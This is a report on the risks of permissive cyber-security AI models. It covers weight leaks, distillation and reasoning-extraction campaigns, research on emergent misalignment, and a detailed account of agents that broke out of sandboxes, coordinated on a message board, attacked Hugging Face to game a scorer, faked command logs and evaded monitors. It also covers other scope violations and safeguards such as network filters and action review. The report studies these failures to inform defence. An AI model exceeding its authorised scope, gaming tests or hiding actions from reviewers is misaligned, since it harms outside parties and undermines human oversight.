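The lack of reported thefts is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. A careful thief would leave few signs, and a company that discovered a theft might not announce it. California's law on reporting AI incidents, for example, covers stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury.

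Weights have leaked from less guarded releases. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a copy of an older Mistral model, as the company's chief executive confirmed. Both companies had given the weights to outsiders, which is a good reason to be wary of installing a permissive variant on customers' own sites, even if those customers pass every check.

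### The precedent of Cobalt Strike

A tool made for security professionals has already become popular with criminals. Cobalt Strike, which dates from 2012, lets a team rehearse an attack on a client's network, including what an intruder does after getting in. Its owner, Fortra, screens buyers, but criminals got round this by using "cracked" copies, mostly older versions altered to run without a licence. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* reports that they downloaded these copies from illegal marketplaces.

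Attackers used a cracked copy of the tool against Ireland's public health service in 2021 and took over more than 80% of its IT system, according to Microsoft. Microsoft also says hackers used cracked copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices in two years. Both state-backed groups and ordinary criminals used the tool, SecurityWeek notes, so a cracked tool can appeal even to attackers who could build their own.

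In April 2023, Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* announced a legal and technical campaign with Fortra and Health-ISAC, a security group for the health sector. A federal court in New York had given them permission to disrupt the servers that criminals were using to run cracked copies of Fortra's security tool Cobalt Strike. In July 2024, the European police agency Europol announced that an international operation had taken down nearly 600 more servers. By March 2025, Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years.

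That is a real success, though it came more than a decade after the tool's release. The 80% figure is Fortra's own, and it counts only copies that investigators could see. Some attackers may have hidden their copies better or switched to other tools, such as the free attack framework Sliver, so the number of attacks may have fallen by much less than 80%.

Investigators could find the cracked copies of Cobalt Strike because the program that an attacker plants on a victim's computer has to contact a control server over the internet. Investigators can scan for these servers, recognise many of them, and ask the hosting company to shut them down. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) reports that the time between finding a server and taking it down had fallen to less than a week in the United States. It attributes much of the improvement in takedown speed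 to Fortra's automated notices to hosting companies.

An attacker can run a stolen model on a private machine with no internet connection, use it to write an exploit, and launch the attack from somewhere else. Police might seize the computers used in the attack, but the model would still be on the private machine, and the exploit might contain no evidence of which model wrote it.

Takedowns would still have some effect, because a model as large as GPT-6 Cyber probably needs expensive hardware. Many criminals would have to rent the hardware or pay someone else to run the model, and police could go after those providers much as they went after the Cobalt Strike servers. That would make a leaked model harder for small criminals to use, but it would do little against a government or a rich ransomware gang with its own machines.

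## Do the added skills and looser refusals spread to other models and other subjects?

A rival can copy some of a model's skill without stealing its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. If someone distilled a permissive variant, its skill at writing exploits could end up in a model that anyone can use. Training a variant to help with hacking might also make it more willing to help with fraud or biological weapons. AI companies have described large distillation campaigns against their general models, but most of the evidence on whether looser refusals spread between subjects comes from fairly small experiments.

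### How one model learns from another

The model that answers the questions is called the teacher, and the model that learns from the answers is called the student. The distiller writes thousands of tasks that require the skill they want, or has a model write them. They send the tasks to the teacher, collect its answers and throw out the bad ones. This is easy with exploits, because the distiller can run each one on a practice machine and keep those that work. They then train the student to predict the teacher's answers one fragment of text at a time, adjusting its weights slightly at each step to make the teacher's next fragment more likely. After enough examples, the student can often do similar tasks that were not in its training data.

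Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks itself and the training rewards success. The teacher can also write new tasks or grade the student's attempts.

A teacher that refuses is a poor source of examples. OpenAI's August completion rates for advanced security requests give a rough idea of how many requests a distiller would have to send to collect 10,000 answers:

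| Teacher | Requests completed | Requests needed for 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% | about 667,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% | 500,000 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% | about 17,500 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% | about 10,500 |

The real difference is probably larger. The few requests Sol completes may well be the mildest, so the student would learn little about the rest. Several hundred thousand refused requests for attack code would also probably attract attention.

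Someone distilling the variant into another model would gain much more from its examples than from its willingness to comply. The examples demonstrate complete attacks, including the mistakes the variant makes and corrects along the way. Removing the student model's refusals costs only a few hundred dollars and doesn't require a permissive teacher.

### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is the most detailed public account of distillation by competitors. It accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in order to improve their own models:

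| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the requests targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, and the use and coordination of tools |

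The campaigns made sixteen million exchanges through 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each, which a busy programmer could reach in a month or two. A usage limit on each account would therefore have done little to stop them. Anthropic says it found them by comparing activity across accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in synchronised patterns, and details attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff.

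Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If the account is right, the companies had set up a supply of training data that they could move from one model to the next, rather than making a single copy of Claude.

The evidence for this comes from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and uses the case to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Its post includes no response from the companies, and outsiders can't check the account records behind it. Anthropic also says that the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but gives no figure. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic accused the companies of violating corporate law,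 but in its post Anthropic alleges only violations of its terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic also acknowledges that distillation is a legitimate technique that AI companies routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models.

Anthropic's list of targets does not include hacking. But a model that gets better at coding and multi-step tool use usually gets better at security work too, so these student models may have gained skills useful for attacks from ordinary Claude without it answering any harmful requests.

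### Protecting the reasoning

Later campaigns have targeted a model's reasoning, the text it produces before it answers. OpenAI keeps the full reasoning private and shows customers a summary. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an operation that began in early July and tried to extract the hidden text. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the models so that the reasoning came out in a form they could collect, without breaking any encryption or entering a database. According to Anthropic, Moonshot had tried something similar with Claude.

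In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presented the practice as a safety problem, particularly for cybersecurity. OpenAI supported the argument with an experiment, which the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 describes in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). OpenAI trained student models from the same base model, some on the teacher's exact reasoning and others on the summaries and final answers that customers can see. The students trained on exact reasoning generally scored higher on security tests.

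*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that the training material covered coding and defensive security work. A distiller may therefore be able to gain much of the relevant skill from requests that an ordinary model would answer. However, the experiment compares two kinds of training and doesn't show how close either group came to the teacher model. The teacher was at the level of Astra, but that doesn't establish whether it was a permissive variant.

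OpenAI has made its models' reasoning much harder to extract. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) reports that in the company's internal tests, attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra and only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. If those rates held outside the tests, a distiller who wanted 10,000 pieces of reasoning would need about 18,500 attempts on the older model and 5 million on the newer one. Some of the defences are outside the model. Classifiers check whether reasoning is leaking into the instructions that a model sends to other software, and if a user edits an earlier message, the system drops the reasoning that followed it.

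GPT-6 Cyber is built on GPT-6 Astra, the model with the 54.0% extraction rate. The external checks may also protect GPT-6 Cyber, but any improvement that came from training GPT-6.2 would not carry over automatically. Measuring GPT-6 Cyber's extraction rate separately would be useful, because its reasoning about a difficult exploit is probably more valuable to someone training another model on it than anything the general model would reveal.

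O’Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to see when an agent is going wrong. Losing it is a serious drawback for security teams, who have good reason to want early warning if an agent is about to touch the wrong machine. OpenAI could perhaps let approved customers read the reasoning on a screen without exporting it in bulk, though someone determined to distill the model could still copy some of it.

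新智元 reports that OpenAI has also been banning thousands to tens of thousands of linked accounts a week, and that when it finds one account in a network, it removes the rest. The aim is to give distillers less material and make it slower and more expensive to get. A high number of bans could mean either that detection is good or that distillers can easily open new accounts. Anthropic describes one reseller's network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

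### Would vetting protect a permissive variant?

Distillers mainly rely on spreading their requests across thousands of ordinary accounts opened with false details. Trusted access prevents this because OpenAI reviews each organisation that applies for a permissive variant. A distiller would have to send all the requests through one or a few approved customers, which makes the traffic easier to notice.

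However, a distiller might not need much traffic. DeepSeek's alleged campaign involved about 150,000 exchanges. If someone wanted the same number from GPT-6 Cyber, with 5,000 tokens per answer, the answers would cost $75,000 at $100 per million output tokens, plus a smaller amount for the questions. A large security firm running agents all day might well generate that much text in its normal work, so a distiller would not stand out by spending or volume.

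The content of requests might not reveal that someone is distilling the model, which means training another model on its answers. A distiller doesn't need to attack anyone and can ask for exploits against practice servers, as an honest researcher would, so monitoring for unauthorised targets would find none. Repetition is a better clue, such as thousands of variations on one narrow task with no connection to any client or product. But it is still ambiguous, because security teams that test hundreds of similar applications also send repetitive requests.

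Anthropic lists programmes for security researchers, students and start-ups among the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. It has since tightened the checks on all three. This shows that distillers and resellers will pose as researchers to get access, but it doesn't show that any of them obtained a model with looser refusals.

There appears to be no public evidence that anyone has distilled a permissive variant. This would be hard to detect from outside, because a model that is good at hacking might have learned it elsewhere. A company that can build its own practice environments, as Z.ai did for GLM-5.3, also has less need to distill one, though distilling GPT-6 Cyber would probably save it some time and computing. Distillation could matter more to a smaller group that has an open-weight model but lacks the expertise to build good practice environments.

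### Does a looser model stay strict on other subjects?

A model uses the same weights to answer questions about hacking, fraud and biology. If training it to refuse fewer security questions weakens a general tendency to refuse, it will also refuse less on fraud and biology, but if it learned to refuse separately in each subject, the change could stay within security. Experiments suggest that refusal is partly general and partly specific to each subject.

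*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the closest experiment to the case of a permissive variant. The researchers trained two small models, from the Mistral and Qwen families, to stop refusing in one area, either cybersecurity or a broader category called safety. They then measured refusals in seven areas, including those two, privacy, bias, toxicity, and medical or legal advice. The training lowered refusals in the chosen area, but it could also lower them in unrelated ones. Removing safety refusals affected other areas more than removing cybersecurity refusals did.

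The researchers also found that adding a small set of examples from the affected areas to the training restored most or all of the models' refusals there, while the models remained looser in the area the researchers had chosen. A developer that makes a permissive variant can do the same by mixing requests about weapons or fraud into the training and rewarding the model for declining them. This protects only the subjects that the developer thinks to include. The models in the study had about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading model has, and the seven areas tested did not include biological weapons or fraud.

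*Not All Refusals Are Equal* (July 2026), a larger study covering 24 models, also found that removing security refusals affected other subjects by very different amounts. Moonshot's Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, went from refusing 100% of security requests to 7%, but it still refused 44% to 88% of requests in most other subjects. This is some reassurance that a large model can become permissive on security without losing its refusals everywhere. But 44% is a low refusal rate for a harmful subject. If Kimi K2 had refused nearly everything in that subject before, as it did with security, it lost more than half of its refusals there.

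These experiments altered finished models from the outside. OpenAI can rerun its whole training process, then test and correct the result before release, so its variants should show less spread than these models did. A developer can still loosen a model by accident. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models after finding that their resistance to jailbreaks had got worse. Both are general models that OpenAI did not intend to make more permissive.

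Fraud is probably the subject most at risk, because it overlaps with security work. A penetration tester may send a client's staff a fake message from the IT department to see who gives away a password, and a criminal can use the same message to rob them. A variant that writes this message for testers has become more permissive about fraud by design. Biology has much less in common with penetration testing, so a looser answer there would be a clearer sign of unintended spread. It would also be more worrying, because OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for biological and chemical capability, so refusals in models this advanced keep users from getting real knowledge.

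### Can narrow training change a model's character?

A model can also change in ways that refusal rates don't capture. In the 2025 paper *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of coding help. In each one, a user asked for ordinary code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The training data contained nothing else harmful.

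Betley and colleagues then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The effect was weaker on a broader set of questions, and the model often behaved normally. Betley and colleagues called the result emergent misalignment because the bad behavior appeared in areas the training did not cover.

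They also ran a control that is directly relevant to security models. They kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. A model trained on this version gave almost no harmful answers to the unrelated questions, so the code alone can't have caused the change. A plausible explanation is that the first model learned to act like an assistant that secretly harms its users, while the second learned to give people what they had openly asked for.

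A permissive variant's training should look more like the security class, because the user is a professional who asks for an exploit and the model provides it openly. If the training examples make the permission clear, they are unlikely to teach the model to act like an assistant that harms people.

That reassurance depends on how the developer words the training examples. The requests in OpenAI's published demonstrations often give no sign that the user has permission. If the training requests don't either, the model may learn to help anyone attack anything, which is closer to the first experiment than to the control. A developer could reduce this risk by stating in each training example that the provider has vetted the user and that the work is authorised.

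Betley and colleagues report another encouraging result in the same paper, from testing a version of GPT-4o trained to comply with harmful requests. It accepted far more of them than the model trained on insecure code, but gave far fewer hostile answers to ordinary questions. A permissive variant could therefore be much more willing to help with harmful requests without becoming very hostile towards people.

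Clear permission also seems to help in reinforcement learning, which companies use heavily to train agents. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues at Anthropic, also 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks. The model then behaved badly in other settings, and even tried to sabotage safety research. When the researchers trained it with instructions that allowed cheating in those tasks, it still cheated, but most of the bad behaviour elsewhere disappeared.

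Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the request. The model then gave hostile answers when the phrase was present and seemed normal without it. A permissive variant might likewise answer everyday questions normally but behave differently in the middle of a long attack exercise, so testing it only on everyday questions could miss the problem.

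### A test that would settle the matter

OpenAI already has most of what it needs to test whether a permissive variant has become looser outside security. It runs Production Benchmarks on its general models and reports the results in its system cards. These benchmarks are sets of difficult conversations, based on real use, in categories of content that the models should not produce. OpenAI could run the same conversations through the permissive variant.

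When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber, it gave completion rates only for security requests and promised a system card with further evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* links to a system card released with that model. To tell whether looser refusals have spread to other subjects, a reader needs refusal rates for both the variant and the general model under the same conditions. A variant that refuses 97% of dangerous biology requests would be worrying if Astra refused 99.9%, but not if Astra also refused 97%.

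A good test would compare the variant with the general model it was built on and with a copy of that model given a similar amount of unrelated training. Testing the copy would show whether looser refusals come from the security training or from further training of any kind. The testers would switch off the classifiers for all three models, because a biology classifier could block the variant's answers and hide that the model itself had not refused.

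Testers would then give each model the same requests about biology, fraud and other subjects as plain questions, with a mention of authorised security work, and partway through a long technical task, in case the looser behaviour appears only there. They should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a model that has become better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones would answer more of these without becoming less safe. They should also ask open-ended questions like those Betley and colleagues used, to look for a change in the model's character.

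The test would have to be large. Suppose the general model answers 1% of harmful biology requests and the variant answers 2%. With 100 requests for each model, the expected result is one answer against two, which could easily be chance. Testers would need about 2,300 requests for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. OpenAI could publish the rates without the requests and let a body such as AISI confirm them.

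## Does the model stay within the limits its user sets?

A permissive variant can cause harm even if its user is honest and nobody has stolen anything. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it said it had strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions, "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment". A misaligned model acts against the intentions of the people who built it or gave it a task. In security work, it might attack a system that the user had no permission to test, as OpenAI's own models did when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

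### How an authorised test can harm someone else

Suppose an online shop hires a security firm to test its website, and the contract covers only the shop's own servers. The firm gives the job to an agent, a model that runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next, often for hours without a person checking each step. In one of the shop's files, the agent finds a password for an account at the company that handles the shop's payments. With that account, the agent could quickly get the customer records it is trying to reach.

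A careful human tester would stop and call the client, because the payment company never agreed to a test. An agent trained with rewards for finishing tasks might carry on and break into the payment company, even though the client never asked it to.

An ordinary model's refusals give some protection here, because a model that refuses all attacks won't attack the wrong target. A permissive variant has to attack the shop but leave the payment company alone, although the commands may be the same in both cases. The only difference is who gave permission, which the agent has to work out from its instructions and respect throughout a long task.

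### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, where an agent has to turn a known flaw into a working exploit. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. The agents could install software only from an internal store, which they all shared.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes earlier problems with the store. On 12 May, an agent in training that lacked a file it needed left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and began leaving their own. By the end of May, some had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' traffic knocked the store offline.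 OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of the store. The company rebuilt it and resumed its security tests on 7 July.

The next day, agents got out again through a different flaw, which the store's maker did not know about. One agent started a new message board inside the store to ask for help with a task it couldn't solve. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research later studied the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

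On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day, agents uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal private data, then others that made the servers run the agents' commands. Within 13 hours of first running a command there, the agents had administrator-level access to parts of the company's systems. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models or datasets.

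The attack weakened partly by luck. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later, without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI linked its models to the intrusion on 20 July, after an alert about agents attacking its own research systems led it to stolen Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. California has sued the company over the attack.

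### Why the agents attacked

No user asked for any of this. In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and said they had broken in to get the answers. Wijk and colleagues instead found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that proved they had completed a task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the codes.

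The two accounts overlap. In their written reasoning, 97 of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour gave information about the scorer as a reason, and 89 mentioned solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to sort these reasons and did not check the results in detail. The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained its code, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes they already had.

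Many agents recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access). A search of the records found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none that had tried.

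The agents treated other people's property as a means to their aim. They showed no particular ill will towards Hugging Face, and they helped one another, some to the detriment of their own tasks. Their behaviour doesn't look like emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model hostile in general.

The investigation had some limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the research model that led the attack. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, though they say the report notes any important redactions. They had far too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse it.

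### Two smaller cases

OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (4 August 2026) describes incidents at two outside testers. These incidents were not part of the Hugging Face attack.

AISI was testing whether agents could break into a simulated network. It gave them internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It told them which networks they could attack and listed some systems they had to leave alone, but it did not tell them what they were allowed to do on the internet. AISI counted 19 events in which agents went too far. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 involved models from another company.

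In one of its two events, Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public, and opened accounts with outside internet services. In the other, it made a server containing attack code in its test environment reachable from the internet. That set-up didn't work, and there is no evidence that it affected anyone. AISI noticed unusual data transfers three days after the test began and contained the activity within about an hour.

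Irregular had told its agents that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one exercise, the target's invented name happened to match a real website's address. A model broke into the real site through a basic flaw, then found and used login details for it. The model appears to have mistaken the site for part of the exercise.

| | Hugging Face | AISI | Irregular |
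|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but the agents broke out | On by choice | On by mistake |
| The agents' view of the limits | Many wrote that the attack was out of scope | Unclear, since the rules did not cover use of the internet | The model seems to have thought it was within them |
| Effect on outsiders | A serious break-in at a real company | Use of real accounts and services, with no known damage | A break-in at a real website |
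| Most direct remedy | Better isolation, and training to respect limits | Clearer instructions | A working network block |

Training a model to respect its limits might have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but would have done little in Irregular's test, where the model had wrong information about what was real. A security firm could also give a model wrong information by mistyping one character of a client's web address.

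### Did the relaxed refusals cause it?

The attack on Hugging Face is weaker evidence of what a permissive variant might do than OpenAI's July statement suggested. OpenAI said then that the models involved had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes". According to later reports, Sol ran without its security classifiers, and Wijk and colleagues write that neither model was "helpful-only", a term for a model trained to comply with nearly everything. Sol's set-up was therefore closer to Daybreak Blue, where OpenAI relaxes the screening around a general model, than to Daybreak Red. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the permissive variant built on Sol, came out on 10 August and played no part in the attack.

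Switching off the classifiers mattered. OpenAI says its normal safeguards would have flagged the agents' work on the riskiest ExploitGym tasks as unsafe. But they would have done so because writing exploits is dangerous, whether or not the target was authorised, so they would have prevented the intrusion by blocking the test itself. Security professionals who need exploits can't use these safeguards, because their work would be blocked too.

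The absence of classifiers also doesn't explain why the agents left their assigned targets. OpenAI's reports point to three other causes.

One is the agents' narrow pursuit of a passing score. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, some of which are probably impossible. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked on a task. OpenAI had trained the research model behind about 95% of the attack to be highly persistent, and found that training had sometimes rewarded the wrong kind of persistence. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time, but the website had no way to set it. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time that way, and received a reward.

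Skill is another cause. These agents got out of the sandbox by finding flaws that the software's maker did not know about, while a weaker model might have tried and failed. But skill explains how they got out better than why they tried, and the model in Irregular's test needed little skill.

The agents were also poorly isolated. Thousands of them shared one store and, until early July, one set of login details for it. OpenAI knew in May that at least one agent had used the message board and reached the internet, but the tests continued.

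OpenAI later measured how often a model broke into systems outside its task while taking ExploitGym, and the preliminary results support the first explanation. The rate fell by more than 99% when the model ran with the standard instructions and surrounding software of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Those instructions tell the model to stay within bounds. If telling a model to respect limits has such a large effect, its willingness to write exploits can't be the only cause of the break-ins.

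The relaxed refusals therefore seem to have enabled the attack more than they caused it. That is only partly reassuring about permissive variants, which are also highly skilled and which customers want to be persistent. It is also unclear whether retraining a model to refuse less makes it more likely to exceed its limits. OpenAI could test this by giving the same tasks, some of them impossible, to GPT-5.6-Cyber and to Sol without classifiers, in a sealed network with decoy systems that are off limits. If the Cyber model attacked the decoys more often, the extra training would be a likely cause.

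### What GPT-6 Cyber's test results mean

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope researchers set. A developer measures this by assigning security tasks with stated limits to an agent and counting the runs in which it exceeds them. OpenAI reports violations in 0.07% of runs for GPT-6 Cyber, 5.51% for an earlier model and none for GPT-6 Astra.

The violation rate fell about 79-fold from the earlier model, from 5.51% to 0.07%. Over 100,000 runs, that would mean about 70 violations instead of 5,510. A security firm that ran the newer model 1,000 times would still have about a 50% chance of at least one violation (1 − 0.9993¹⁰⁰⁰). Many violations might be trivial, such as scanning one address too many, but they count the same in this rate as a break-in at another company.

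Astra had no violations even though it lacks GPT-6 Cyber's extra security training, which suggests that much of the improvement came with the new base model. The difference between Astra's result and GPT-6 Cyber's 0.07% violation rate could be chance, so it doesn't show that the extra training made GPT-6 Cyber slightly worse. A rate of 0.07% requires at least about 1,400 runs, and in 1,400 runs it would be a single violation. If Astra had the same underlying rate, it would get through that many runs without a violation about 37% of the time. The difference would be stronger evidence if there were many more runs.

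Refusals could also distort the comparison. A model that declines a task can't exceed its limits, so each refusal would count as a run without a violation. A fair comparison would count only the runs in which the model attempted the task.

### What a low violation rate can miss

OpenAI's other tests of Astra show a smaller improvement. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The results are compatible, because the simulation used ordinary coding tasks rather than security work and its flags covered more than exceeding a scope. But they suggest that a near-perfect score on one test may not carry over to other kinds of work.

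A week after Astra's release, OpenAI revised its system card to say that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". One reason is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave better as a result. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote at length about how the scorer would judge them. A similar model might stay within its limits during a test because it expects someone to check, then exceed them when a customer uses it.

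A test with clearly stated limits is also weak evidence of how a model behaves when the limits are unclear. Clients often give testers incomplete lists of their systems, or forget that another company runs some of them. A developer could therefore include tasks in which permission is ambiguous and the right response is to stop and ask. It could also include tasks with no permitted solution, since these were the main reason the ExploitGym agents left their sandboxes. On these tasks, the score should depend on whether the agent admits that it can't finish.

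Violations may also come in clusters. The estimate of 70 in 100,000 runs is an average, so it is a poor guide to the worst day if agents can influence one another. On the morning of 11 July, after one agent confirmed a way into Hugging Face's data, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Testing agents one at a time would miss this effect, so developers should also test them in groups, with one agent inviting the others to break the rules.

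### Sandboxes and action review

A security firm can put a filter on the network that lets the agent reach only the addresses in the contract, so the customer doesn't have to rely on the model's good behaviour alone. In the online shop example, the filter would block access to the payment company even if the agent had the password. It would also have protected the real website in Irregular's test.

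A network filter can contain an agent only if the agent can't take control of the filter or of anything the filter lets it reach. OpenAI's sandboxes restricted network access, but the agents got around this by taking over the store they were allowed to use. OpenAI has since removed that store from the research environment and now requires risky code there to run in stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network control. A security firm can't copy this completely, because its agent has to reach a client's live systems. Once the agent has broken into one, it may be able to reach other companies from there.

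Another safeguard is to check each risky action before it happens. OpenAI recommends that customers use Codex's auto-review mode, in which a second model examines commands that need special permission and either blocks them or refers them to the user. In preliminary tests on records from the Hugging Face attack, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI did not report how often it would flag legitimate work, which matters in penetration testing because many authorised commands look dangerous. The reviewer would need the list of permitted targets, and a person would have to decide on the commands it refers.

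The July attack also revealed two weaknesses in this kind of review. First, the agents developed a way to make their records show one command while another ran, so a reviewer needs to see the command that the machine will actually execute. About 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues studied contained faked entries, all apparently small experiments. Second, the reviewer's judgement can be unreliable. When Wijk and colleagues used Sol to analyse the attack, it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was examining.

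Combining safeguards helps if they fail independently. Suppose a network filter stops 90% of the 70 violations expected in 100,000 runs, and a reviewer catches 80% of the rest. About 1.4 violations would remain (70 × 0.10 × 0.20). These percentages are invented, and the real result would probably be worse, because an agent skilled enough to defeat the filter is also more likely to fool the reviewer.

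Customers who connect their own software to the model have to supply their own instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI's experiment with the Codex instructions suggests that these can make a very large difference. These customers should at least state which systems are off limits, explain how the agent may use the internet, and tell it to stop when a task looks impossible.

OpenAI also monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever a customer's agent uses tools, which should cover GPT-6 Cyber. In its own research, it now monitors the models' written reasoning much more widely. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But such monitoring may become less reliable. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what its reasoning reveals, and when testers told it to sabotage certain tasks, it could sometimes evade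 OpenAI's monitors.

An alert also has to lead someone to act, and the one on 27 June did not. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI's new system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they have to pause the work. Monitoring and the other new controls add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of OpenAI's training. A small security firm would struggle to match this, and it may have nobody awake to stop an agent left running overnight.

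## How does biology decide which dangerous research may be done and published?

OpenAI decides for itself whether to train a permissive variant and who may use it. By contrast, a virologist who wants to make a flu virus more contagious, to learn how a pandemic might begin, usually needs approval from outside the laboratory, at least if the US government is funding the work. US officials have rewritten the rules for such research repeatedly since 2012, so there is a record of what this kind of review catches and misses.

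Dual-use research of concern is legitimate life-science research whose results others could directly misapply to threaten health, farming or the environment. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, traces this definition to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government. The word "directly" matters because almost any knowledge of how a disease works might eventually help an attacker. A narrower category, often called gain-of-function research of concern, covers experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous to people. For these experiments, laboratory accidents are as much of a worry as deliberate misuse.

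The government's main lever is money. It attaches conditions to research grants, and a university that breaks them can lose its funding.

### The first list of worrying experiments

In 2001, Australian researchers reported that they had accidentally made a strain of mousepox that could kill vaccinated mice. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, notes fears that terrorists might try something similar with smallpox.

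Partly in response, a committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, published a report in 2004 naming seven kinds of experiment that should be reviewed before anyone does them. They include making a vaccine ineffective and helping a pathogen spread. The Fink report also called for a national advisory board, which became the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The board proposed a national review process in 2007, but the government had not adopted one when two papers on bird flu reached the board in 2011.

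### The H5N1 papers

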